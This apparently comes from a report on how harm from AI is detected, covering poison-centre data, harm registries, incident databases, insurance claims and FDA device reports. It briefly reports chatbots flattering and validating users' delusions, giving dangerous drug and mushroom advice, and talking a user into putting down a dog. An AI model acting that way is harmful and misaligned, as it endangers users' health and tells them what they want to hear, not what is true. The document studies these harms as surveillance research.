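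The centre then uploads the record to the National Poison Data System (NPDS), a shared database owned by the centres' national association. Centres upload records about every five minutes, and the codes cover more than 490,000 products and substances, according to America's Poison Centers' *Poison Exposure Data Dashboards*.

In these records, an exposure is contact with a possible poison, not with an AI system. The National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports 2,092,689 human exposures that year, about six for every 1,000 people. Of these, 83% had at most a minor effect. The centres also took 285,736 information calls, in which the caller had a question but no known exposure.

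Following up cases makes the data more reliable. *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Cases Reported to United States Poison Centers, 2017–2022* covers the family of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Ozempic. It excludes 246 cases in which specialists had confirmed there was no exposure and 24 in which the symptoms were unrelated to the drug, leaving 5,713. Specialists can also record that an exposure was "probably not responsible" for the symptoms, and *Differences in Marine Toxin Poisonings Reported to US Poison Centers After Pandemic* excludes fish poisonings with that code. An NPDS record can therefore include a rough judgement about cause, which a hospital's diagnostic codes usually lack.

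### Looking for anomalies

Under CDC's *National Chemical and Radiological Surveillance Program*, scientists check NPDS every day for anomalies, such as an unusual number of calls or a rise in a particular symptom. If an anomaly looks serious, they may alert the state health department and help it investigate. Between 17 May and 17 June 2012, for example, poison centres reported 485 cases of children exposed to laundry pods. The largest American manufacturer added a double latch to its lids partly because of the investigation that followed. Poison-centre data on e-cigarettes also informed a law requiring child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine.

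Most anomalies turn out to be unimportant. According to the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*, the system had detected more than 230,000 since September 2006. Investigators had confirmed just over 1,500 of these, or roughly one in 150, as significant for public health.

A low yield is hard to avoid when a computer makes so many comparisons. If poison centres normally get two calls a month about a substance, they will get seven or more by chance in only about one month in 220. But the system was running 353 surveillance definitions by the time of the 2013 report, and if each had the same odds, there would be one or two false alarms a month. Staff can tolerate this because they can check an alarm against the records or phone the centre that took the calls.

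### How AI advice gets lost

Poison centres have advantages for detecting harm from AI advice. The specialist has to ask what happened, which gives the caller an opportunity to mention a chatbot. Callers also have a reason to be frank because they want help. The chat will often still be on their phone.

The national data have no obvious place to record where someone got the idea to take a substance. The published categories for the reason behind an exposure are unintentional, intentional, adverse reaction, other and unknown. A specialist could write "ChatGPT" in the case notes, but an analyst who selects records by substance code would not see it.

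Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes three poisonings that followed AI advice. A man in Japan ate foraged mushrooms after AI told him they were edible. A 19-year-old in California died after combining kratom with the sedative Xanax, which ChatGPT had told him would "smooth out" his high. The third is the bromide case. An American poison centre would code the three cases under different substances, so even a hundred poisonings as varied as these might not trigger an alarm. An alarm would be likely only if chatbots kept recommending the same substance.

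The toxicology literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no case series of poisonings that followed AI advice. Such poisonings may be rare, but toxicologists also have no code for finding them.

Poison centres have recorded people's motives before. After the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan, CDC tracked calls to American poison centres about potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and documented harm to people who had taken it because they feared radiation. In 2019, five centres worked with CDC to interview 55 people who had called about toxic algae, and learned that few had come across any warnings.

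Poison centres could survey adults who poisoned themselves while trying to improve their health, asking where they got the idea. If respondents often named chatbots, the centres would have grounds for adding a permanent code for AI advice, which a specialist could enter in seconds.

A new code would not capture people who never call a poison centre. Drummond reports that some people prefer AI because it feels anonymous, although many chatbots store their conversations and poison-centre calls are confidential. Under-20s also made up 55% of the exposures reported to poison centres in 2024. Adults aged 20 to 69, who probably make most of the requests to chatbots for health advice, had less than a quarter of the under-20s' rate of reported exposures.

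Chatbots can also direct people to poison centres. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine, the platform recommended* describes a case in which an AI platform recommended calling the Poison Help line. If a company updated its chatbot to give this advice more often, calls would rise even if poisonings did not. If the chatbot started answering such questions itself, calls might fall while poisonings rose.

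### Designing a registry for AI harm

Poison centres handle poisonings, so a woman whose husband has come to believe that his chatbot is a god would need to report it elsewhere. The National Pesticide Information Center, an American telephone service, shows how a registry for one type of product can work. *Longitudinal trends in organophosphate incidents reported to the National Pesticide Information Center* describes how a trained specialist tries to collect the product's name and registration number, the symptoms, and how the exposure happened. The report can come from the affected person or from someone close to the event, such as a relative or doctor. The event must be less than two years old, but it need not have made anyone ill. A toxicologist then reviews every human case to judge whether the symptoms fit what is known about the pesticide.

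Most of the poison-centre model would work for AI. Some pesticide labels direct people to a poison centre, and a chatbot's menu could include a similar link. But people also need a reason to call. A poison centre tells a frightened parent what to do, and an AI registry would have to offer comparable help, such as finding a psychiatrist or advising relatives on how to talk to someone with delusions. Without such help, most reports would come from people who were angry or unusually public-spirited.

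A trained interviewer would get better information than a web form. For example, the interviewer could ask why someone stopped taking their tablets before mentioning AI, to avoid suggesting the answer. The "technological history" that Au Yeung and colleagues propose for psychiatrists includes other useful questions, such as whether the person typed or spoke to the chatbot, whether they had given it a name, and whether its answers had influenced any important decisions. But long interviews put people off, so the registry should require only a few fields.

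| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT, on a phone | Identifies the company to contact |
| Version | Not known | Allows comparison before and after an update |
| Dates | Daily use from March, first symptoms in May | Establishes whether use came before the harm |
| Purpose of use | Asking about side effects of a medicine | Separates health advice from companionship or work |
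| Outcome | Stopped the medicine, in hospital for nine days | Allows reviewers to apply a case definition |
| Saved conversation | Yes, shared with consent | Allows reviewers to compare the advice with what the person did |

Few callers will know which version they used, but reviewers can often work it out from the date. The saved conversation is the most urgent item to collect, because the user might delete it. The interviewer should help the caller save a copy during the first call, even if the caller hasn't yet decided whether to share it.

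Someone should call again after a few weeks. By then, the hospital may have a firmer diagnosis or have found another cause, and the family may know whether the symptoms eased when the person stopped using the chatbot. A clinician could then grade the case, as the toxicologist does for pesticides.

The registry also needs an owner that can pay interviewers for years, protect the records and get developers to respond. A developer would be a poor choice because it has a stake in the results, and people harmed by a rival's product would have little reason to call it. A charity, a patient safety organisation or a regulator would be more credible, and each has a relevant effort or proposal.

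### The Human Line Project accounts

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, has come closest to running a registry of harm from chatbots. Between August 2025 and February 2026, people used a form on its website to report harm to their own mental health or that of someone they knew. The group removed identifying details and passed 237 responses to researchers at King's College London, who published their analysis in September 2026 as *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*.

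The researchers removed duplicates, blank forms and accounts with too little detail, leaving 185 accounts. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and another rater settled disagreements. The head of the support group is a co-author, but the King's researchers did the coding and analysis independently.

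The raters judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts (55%), and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. By comparison, the Danish and Vanderbilt searches together found 39 patients with delusions or psychosis as their main problem. But the accounts are much weaker evidence about each individual, because nobody could check the diagnoses. Even trained raters agreed only moderately on whether a short description showed delusions (Cohen's kappa = 0.52).

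Relatives and users described different things:

| Mentioned in the account | Users' own accounts | Other people's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Someone with a delusion often cannot recognise it. A wife can see that her husband has stopped meeting his friends, but she may not know what the chatbot told him. The difference between users' and relatives' reports could also mean that relatives tend to report more severe cases. In addition, the form for relatives had a direct question about isolation, which would encourage them to mention it. Ideally, a registry should collect both accounts of the same case.

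Only 55 of the 185 accounts (30%) mentioned that a health professional had seen the person. The true share may be higher, because the accounts may be incomplete. Even so, many of these cases may have left no medical record for a hospital search to find. The accounts also include 61 relationship breakdowns, 31 lost jobs and five people who lost custody of a child, all harms that a hospital has little reason to record.

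These numbers don't measure the rate of harm among chatbot users, because the accounts came only from people who found the support group, believed that a chatbot was to blame and were willing to write about it. More than two-thirds of these people were in North America. ChatGPT featured in 68% of accounts, which may reflect its popularity more than any special danger. The researchers describe their results as preliminary signal detection that cannot show prevalence or cause.

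The timing is hard to interpret. Harm began mostly between April and September 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened in August, when people were probably more likely to report recent events than older ones. Only 86 accounts gave the month when the harm began, so reviewers could not establish for the others that chatbot use came first.

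Some information is missing because of the form. The version for relatives had a question about the platform but none about the model version, the start of use or any saved conversation. Its questions about the affected person also included "What is your gender?", so a mother writing about her son could reasonably have answered for either of them. An interviewer would have noticed the confusion and asked again.

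### Reports from clinicians

In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, extended its problem reporting network to errors by AI tools in patient care. The network has collected reports about medical devices and other health technology since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can report errors confidentially, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which gives busy staff a reason to report. If they find a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

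This arrangement has most of what a registry needs, including follow-up and an established owner. It is best suited to tools that clinicians use themselves, such as X-ray software or AI scribes. It could easily miss a chatbot that someone used at home, unless a clinician learned about the chat and thought to report it.

Staff also have to notice the error. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was too small and specialised to show how often AI errors happen in hospitals, but the large share who were unsure suggests that many errors will go unreported because staff cannot tell whether they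 have seen one.

ECRI's chief executive said in November that the network had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management (2026). No count or analysis of these reports appears to be public yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has hired ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use.

### The Yellow Card proposal

Patients and health professionals in the United Kingdom can report suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme, run by the medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA). Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the scheme to cover mental health harm from AI. The regulator already has a Yellow Card page for software, apps and AI, so the main change would be to include harm from general-purpose chatbots, which companies do not market as medical products.

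Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a shared reporting channel would combine what clinicians and developers each know, and would alert regulators, who can enforce rules but don't learn about the cases. They also want developers to give users and families a way to report harm. They think regulators could make parts of the system compulsory, much as device manufacturers must already report some kinds of harm.

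A regulator would be a stronger owner of a registry than a support group because it could demand answers from a company. But a Yellow Card offers the sender no immediate help, and a family in crisis might not think of a medicines regulator. A partnership could work better, in which a charity talks to families and forwards their reports to the regulator if they agree.

### Incident databases built from news stories

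The best-known databases of AI harm depend largely on journalists. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository collect publicly reported events that people submit and editors review. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reports that 499 incidents in the two databases involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

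Most of these incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, often through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. In some cases, criminals imitated a company's executives to steal money. A registry that relied on chatbot users and their families would miss most of these victims, so the databases would usefully complement it.

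The two databases are much less useful for estimating how common each harm is. Li and colleagues warn that they may overrepresent sensational or easily understood events, and that gradual harms are unlikely to appear because both databases define an incident as a single event. A delusion that develops over six months, for example, fits that definition poorly unless it ends in a newsworthy event such as an arrest or a death.

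The choice of source also affects which psychiatric harms seem most common. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review of news coverage, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequently reported outcomes. Of the 185 Human Line Project accounts, 102 involved delusions, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. Suicides may be more likely to make the news, or bereaved families may prefer to approach a journalist or a lawyer than the project.

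News stories also omit details that a database editor usually cannot find out. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had come to harm, they coded the worst plausible outcome. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they assumed this was the wrong decision. An interviewer at a registry could have phoned the owner and asked what the vet thought.

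## Insurance claims

Insurers learn about harm through requests for payment, and they keep records of it for years. They use the word "claim" for two different things. A health insurance claim is a bill that a hospital, clinic or pharmacy sends to a patient's insurer. In a liability claim, someone seeks compensation from a person or organisation that allegedly caused harm, and that party's insurer may investigate, defend the case and pay. Health insurance claims cover millions of people but contain little information about how an injury happened. Liability claims are few and arrive late, but somebody has usually investigated what went wrong.

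### Bills for treatment

Researchers can identify some self-harm using only the diagnostic codes in health insurance claims. The Sentinel Initiative's *Intentional Self-Harm Algorithm* describes the rule the FDA used in a study of migraine drugs through Sentinel, its drug safety monitoring network. A patient counted as a case if the main diagnosis for a hospital stay was psychiatric, such as depression or mania, and the hospital or emergency department also coded an injury typical of self-harm, such as asphyxiation, certain poisonings or an open wound to the wrist or forearm.

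The wound codes do not include intent, so the rule treats a wound code combined with a psychiatric hospital stay as a sign of it. A patient admitted for depression who also had a dog bite on the forearm could count, because open bites are on the list. Someone whose cut wrist needed only stitches in the emergency department would not count without a psychiatric hospital stay. The FDA warns that the rule suited this study and may not suit others.

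Claims also include the drugs that pharmacies dispense, but they don't record chatbot use because nobody bills health insurers for it. If self-harm admissions rose, claims could not show whether chatbot users accounted for the rise. Researchers could still use claims to measure outcomes if they collected data on chatbot use another way, such as by surveying people who agree to have their claims looked up.

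Some AI tools that clinicians use do appear on bills. American doctors bill for procedures with a separate set of more than 11,000 codes called CPT, and the American Medical Association (AMA, 2025) describes how these codes have adapted to AI. Hogan Lovells' *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services* describes a CPT taxonomy that separates assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI services. An analyst could find everyone whose scan had a billed AI analysis and calculate what share received a late cancer diagnosis. But if a hospital pays for its X-ray software out of its general budget, the patient's bill will probably not mention it.

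### How malpractice insurers code a claim

Malpractice claims allege that a clinician or hospital harmed a patient through negligence. Candello, a division of the Harvard hospitals' insurer CRICO, pools about a third of all US malpractice cases in a database. CRICO says these include open cases and cases closed without payment, so the database covers far more than court judgments.

Nurses code each case using a list of more than 250 contributing factors, and one case can have several. CRICO found that 22% of 27,919 claims made between 2018 and 2023 involved a failure to appreciate and reconcile signs, symptoms or test results. If a radiologist trusted X-ray software and missed a tumour, the case could easily fall into this group and look the same as one in which the tumour was missed without software.

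Electronic health records once posed the same problem. By 2012, 44% of US hospitals had at least a basic system, up from 12% in 2009, but coders had no specific way to record the errors that came with these systems. CRICO's *Malpractice Claims Analysis Confirms Risks in EHRs* describes how the company asked its members about their concerns, drafted new codes and tested them on three sets of claims. Fifteen codes came into use in January 2013. The first 147 cases had cost $61 million in payments and legal expenses, or about $415,000 each.

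*Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims* (Graber, Siegal and colleagues, 2019) analysed 248 cases involving health information technology that coders processed in 2012 and 2013. These were under 1% of the cases in the database, and more than 80% of them involved moderate or severe harm. Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety* reports that 58% had a problem with the system or its design and 63% had a problem with how people used it; some had both.

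The individual cases were more useful than the percentages because designers can fix the faults involved without knowing how common they are. In one case, a field was too small for a patient's complaint of sudden chest pain with burning in the upper abdomen, so the entry mentioned only the abdomen. Nobody did an electrocardiogram, and the patient had a cardiac event days later. In another, the software marked a test result as signed when no doctor had read it, and a patient with two cancers received treatment for only one.

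The Health Care Blog's *What do we know about medical errors associated with electronic medical records* (2016), which reprinted these examples when the study first appeared, praised the data but called it a "pinhole view". It argued that people probably know of less than 1% or 2% of the real errors, and that reporting those few gives false comfort. The percentage is a guess, but the objection is sound, because the 248 cases showed several ways records systems can hurt patients but not how often they do.

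A code can also be wrong about what caused the harm. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023) had physicians review summaries of 238 claims that coders had labelled as diagnosis-related with a health record factor. The physicians judged that the record system had potentially contributed to a diagnostic error in 122 claims, which gives the label a positive predictive value of about 51%, and they could not tell in another 33. A label for AI factors would probably be no more accurate at first, since coders would have less experience with it.

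### Looking for AI in the claims

CRICO does not appear to have announced a contributing factor for AI. In a February 2025 newsletter, CRICO (2025) discussed AI mainly as something that might prevent diagnostic errors or cause new ones, and illustrated this with older diagnosis claims. It advised clinicians to record when and how they use AI recommendations. Until a specific factor exists, coders would probably put an AI scribe's mistake under incorrect information in the health record, along with typing errors.

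The position in England looks similar. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the National Health Service and publishes the freedom of information requests it receives. In NHS Resolution's *Artificial Inteligence (FOI_6764)*, someone asks for claims that refer to AI, expects that AI is "not a recorded term" and suggests a keyword search instead. A later request, NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*, asks for claims in which software or AI was blamed. NHS Resolution filed it under the three causes in its title, presumably the closest categories available.

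Asking insurers directly is faster than waiting for codes. *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* (Bolivar) reports on a 2026 survey of 13 insurers that cover large American law firms. Seven had seen AI-related claims increase over the previous year. The survey concerns lawyers' mistakes and does not cover injuries, but researchers could ask medical insurers the same question. Insurers and legal advisers may also hear about concerns before anyone makes a claim. Mostafapour led a study of 46 requests from Canadian physicians for medico-legal advice about AI.

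Public court cases are a poor substitute for insurance claims. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a Stanford review of 51 cases that alleged physical injury from AI or other software, a category much broader than AI alone. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but quoted a physician and lawyer who warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

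Totals for AI lawsuits can also mislead. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that only 10.2% of the cases were personal injury claims, and that even these concerned matters such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data.

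### Insurers exclude generative AI

Most businesses also carry general liability insurance, which typically pays if, for example, a customer slips on a wet floor or a product injures someone. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered harm from it by default. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI with a January 2026 edition date. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, describes three of them.

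| ISO form | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

ISO defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A chatbot fits this definition, but X-ray software that only scores images might not. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* predicts lawsuits over such definitions. The ISO forms are for general liability policies, so they should have little direct effect on the malpractice claims in Candello.

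The exclusions have spread quickly. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, found 4,078 state-level records of the exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. A record means an insurer has filed the wording with a state, but does not show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

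Suppose a gym offers its members a chatbot coach, and a member collapses after following its advice to fast for ten days. If the gym's policy contains the broadest exclusion, the owner may see no point in telling the insurer. A lawyer may also turn the member away, since a small gym without coverage has little money to pay damages. Then no insurer would have a file on the collapse. If the owner does file a claim, they might be tempted to describe bad dietary advice and leave out the chatbot.

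A dispute over an exclusion can also produce evidence. If the insurer refuses to pay and the gym objects, someone must decide whether the collapse arose out of generative AI. Lawyers may ask for the chat, the product's settings and the member's medical file, which a hospital coder would never see together. Without an exclusion, the insurer could have paid without determining whether the advice came from a chatbot or a trainer.

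The legal test is looser than a case definition, however. Rosanes explains that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could find a later claim on that project excluded. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that handles insurance disputes, writes in *The AI Coverage Gap* that even incidental use may be enough to exclude a claim. A ruling that harm "arose out of" AI might therefore support only a grade of "possible". Insurers also have a financial incentive to blame AI, and customers have one to deny its role.

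The exclusions will probably hinder the counting of cases more than they help it. Claims that are never filed leave no record, and disputes are expensive and can end in private settlements. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's article said in July that no leading court case had yet tested the exclusions, and expected the first disputes to involve professional errors and company directors. Those cases may mostly concern financial loss rather than injury.

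New AI insurance policies could recover some of the lost information. Big I describes a Testudo policy that covers injuries from relying on AI output, and claims under it would be labelled as AI-related from the start. But Testudo did not initially plan to cover companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, so these claims would provide little information about people who use ChatGPT at home.

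### Filters between a harm and a visible claim

Most harm from AI will never become a liability claim that researchers can see. Someone first has to realise that something went wrong, and the case can then drop out at several later stages.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harm that could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Insured party | The claim targets someone with relevant insurance | A man becomes delusional while using an open-weight model on his own computer |
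| Legal fault | The target breached a legal duty | A doctor reasonably relied on software that missed a tumour |
| Sufficient damages | The likely compensation justifies the cost of a case | A chatbot's false alarm causes two weeks of anxiety |
| Settlement | The facts come out before the parties settle | An insurer pays early to avoid legal fees |
| Confidentiality | Outsiders can see the file or a useful summary | The parties agree to keep the terms and evidence secret |

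If AI systems harmed 1,000 people and half of the remaining cases passed each of the five filters, about 31 would be visible. The real proportions are unknown and must vary widely. A tumour missed in a hospital is probably more likely to pass every filter than a delusion that developed at home, because the hospital has malpractice insurance and medical records. The damages filter also helps explain why over 80% of Graber and colleagues' cases involved moderate or severe harm, so that figure does not show that most errors involving health records are that serious.

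Claims can take even longer than inquests. Krevat and colleagues studied claims that closed between 2015 and 2021, and some concerned events as far back as 1987. Few claims will take that long.

### Sharing loss data and keeping the evidence

Malpractice insurers already share some data through the MPL Association, their American trade body, which combines figures from member companies and releases them in aggregate to protect confidentiality. The aggregated data can show broad trends, but a researcher looking for a few AI cases would need details of individual claims.

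*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed system for AI. Insurers would build a shared incident database from public reports and their customers' private data, using a standard set of categories. They would also encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, which would preserve the facts even if the settlement stayed secret. Governments would make disclosure mandatory for severe incidents.

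Trout and colleagues cite as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice data to improve medical practice, and credit it with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. They also argue that insurers have less reason to hoard data on AI, because the technology changes so fast that old losses soon stop predicting new ones. This is a good argument for sharing, but it also means a pooled database would need recent claims to be of much use. The contributors include people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so many of them have an interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

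A shared database is only as good as the evidence behind each claim. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose a test called CER, which scores three things from 0 to 3:

- **Control boundary:** whether technical limits restricted what the AI system could do.
- **Evidence reconstruction:** whether surviving records show what it did and how that led to the loss.
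- **Insurance response:** whether a policy covers the loss.

The evidence score is the most useful for surveillance. Leung and colleagues want organisations to keep the prompts, the model version, any documents the system retrieved, its actions and any human approvals. For a missed tumour, the equivalent would be the original image, the software's version and output, and a record of when the radiologist saw that output. CER also requires AI to have been a substantial cause of the loss, a stricter standard than "arising out of". The insurance score matters much less here, because an injury with good evidence counts as a case even if it was uninsured.

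Both proposals focus on AI that organisations use. CER covers only systems that the insured organisation operates, so it could apply to a hospital's X-ray software but not to a patient's private use of ChatGPT. Organisations may also hesitate to keep detailed logs that a claimant's lawyer could use against them.

Adding an AI factor to Candello would be a much smaller project, and CRICO already has the coders and the experience of 2013. The factor should distinguish tools that clinicians used from chatbots that patients consulted on their own, and include a "not known" option. Coders could then search the summaries of older claims for AI terms, as researchers have done with psychiatric notes, and physicians could check the matches before anyone counted them.

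## What medical device surveillance shows

Companies that make chatbots seldom have to report harm from their products, but US law requires makers of medical devices to tell the FDA when a device may have killed or seriously injured someone. The FDA publishes these reports. Its list of devices that contain AI had 1,247 entries on 28 August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), and most are for radiology. Reports about these devices are the best available test of whether compulsory reporting can detect harm from AI.

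### Who has to report, and what

Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals and nursing homes, have a duty to report. A manufacturer has to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It also has to report a malfunction that harmed nobody if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone next time. Events involving user error, poor design or poor labelling can also be reportable.

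Suppose an update to X-ray software starts attaching results to the wrong patients, and a radiologist notices before anyone starts treatment. The manufacturer must report the fault within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, for instance by withdrawing the update from every hospital. A hospital must report a death or serious injury within ten working days but does not have to report a malfunction. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

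The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Each report has a narrative and an event type, which is usually death, injury or malfunction.

Reports also carry problem codes, which researchers can translate into a shared vocabulary from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The vocabulary sorts device problems into 27 broad categories, including A11 for software, A09 for wrong or unexpected output, A23 for problems with how people used the device, and A26 for reports with too little information to classify. AI has no broad category and falls under A11 with other software.

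### What the reports on AI devices contain

Reports about software used to be extremely rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under the product codes for stand-alone medical software, out of 5.1 million reports on all devices.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices already on the market. Its data cover 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

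| Type of device | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrometer that identifies microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Blood glucose meter with an app | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Software that analyses blood flow in the heart | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| 17 other types | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported types account for about 82%. By either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none. The spectrometer and the glucose meter may have more reports because they have more users or because their makers are more careful about reporting, rather than because they are more dangerous. MAUDE has no denominator that would distinguish these explanations.

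Manufacturers filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, and many had little to do with AI. In one report, a user had put an expired cartridge of test strips into a glucose meter. A system that relays alarms from heart monitors to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure could seriously harm another patient. Ranking devices by number of reports would make the glucose meter seem like a much bigger problem than the alarm system, because it had far more reports.

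Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but neither report attributes the death to it. One woman phoned to report her husband's death and later clarified that it was unrelated to the meter. The other user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter contributed. An analyst who counted event types without reading the narratives would have attributed two deaths to AI devices without evidence.

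Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a report about the heart software. A patient got a reassuring result but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. The reporting rules do count user error, so the manufacturer was arguably right to file the report, but the label describes only what happened to the patient and doesn't show whether AI contributed.

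All 943 reports omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general. Without a location, nobody can check whether an algorithm fails more often in one kind of hospital. Manufacturers sometimes tried to get the missing information but couldn't, for example when a glucose meter user refused to help with troubleshooting.

Report narratives give more information about the AI's role than event types do, but often not enough to establish whether the AI was involved. In 2024 Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 (25.2%) were possibly related to the AI. They could not tell for another 148 (34.5%). The true share could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%, depending on how many of the possible and undecided cases involved the AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) similarly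 conclude in *From model failure to system harm* that such reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the data fed into it and the people using it.

Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. Schneider describes a 2025 study in *The BMJ* of 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. They sent 71% within 30 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports. For one glucose monitor, on-time reports arrived steadily but all the late ones arrived in the month of its recall, so anyone watching the monthly counts would have seen nothing unusual until the company had already acted.

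### Recalls without a matching report

A recall is another sign that a device has a problem. It can mean taking the product back, but for software it often means a correction. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched for each one in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

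| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or notice found | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| Neither found | 22 | 804 | 826 |
| Total | 43 | 860 | 903 |

If a recall marks a device with a real problem, these sources together flagged 21 of the 43 problem devices (a sensitivity of 49%), and 21 of the 77 devices they flagged had a problem (a positive predictive value of 27%). MAUDE alone had reports on only 14 of the 43. Still, devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to be recalled as devices with neither.

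The sensitivity may be too high. Ren and colleagues included everything published up to August 2024, so some reports may have followed the recall, and a European notice may announce the same correction as an American recall. But they matched records by company and product name, which could miss reports where a name was misspelt and make the sensitivity too low.

Codes for problems with how people used the device appeared for 12 of the recalled devices, and codes for software problems appeared for 11, so a surveillance system that looked only for faulty algorithms would miss many of the problems. Reports coded as having insufficient information are also worth reviewing, because 9 of the 18 devices with such a report had a recall.

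MedTech Dive describes another study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls up to November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The lead author, Tinglong Dai, said the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Better testing beforehand might have caught some of the early faults sooner than waiting for patients to report them.

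### Errors that do not look like malfunctions

Reporting rules for medical devices were developed around objects such as stents and hip implants. A crack in one patient's implant is clearly a fault, but AI can fail in ways that are not visible in any one patient.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient they have an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because about 20% of patients given that estimate should be healthy. Suppose it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. The device is badly miscalibrated, since 70 are healthy instead of the expected 20. But none of the 70 can know whether they are among the 20 expected errors or the 50 extra ones, so none has a malfunction to report.

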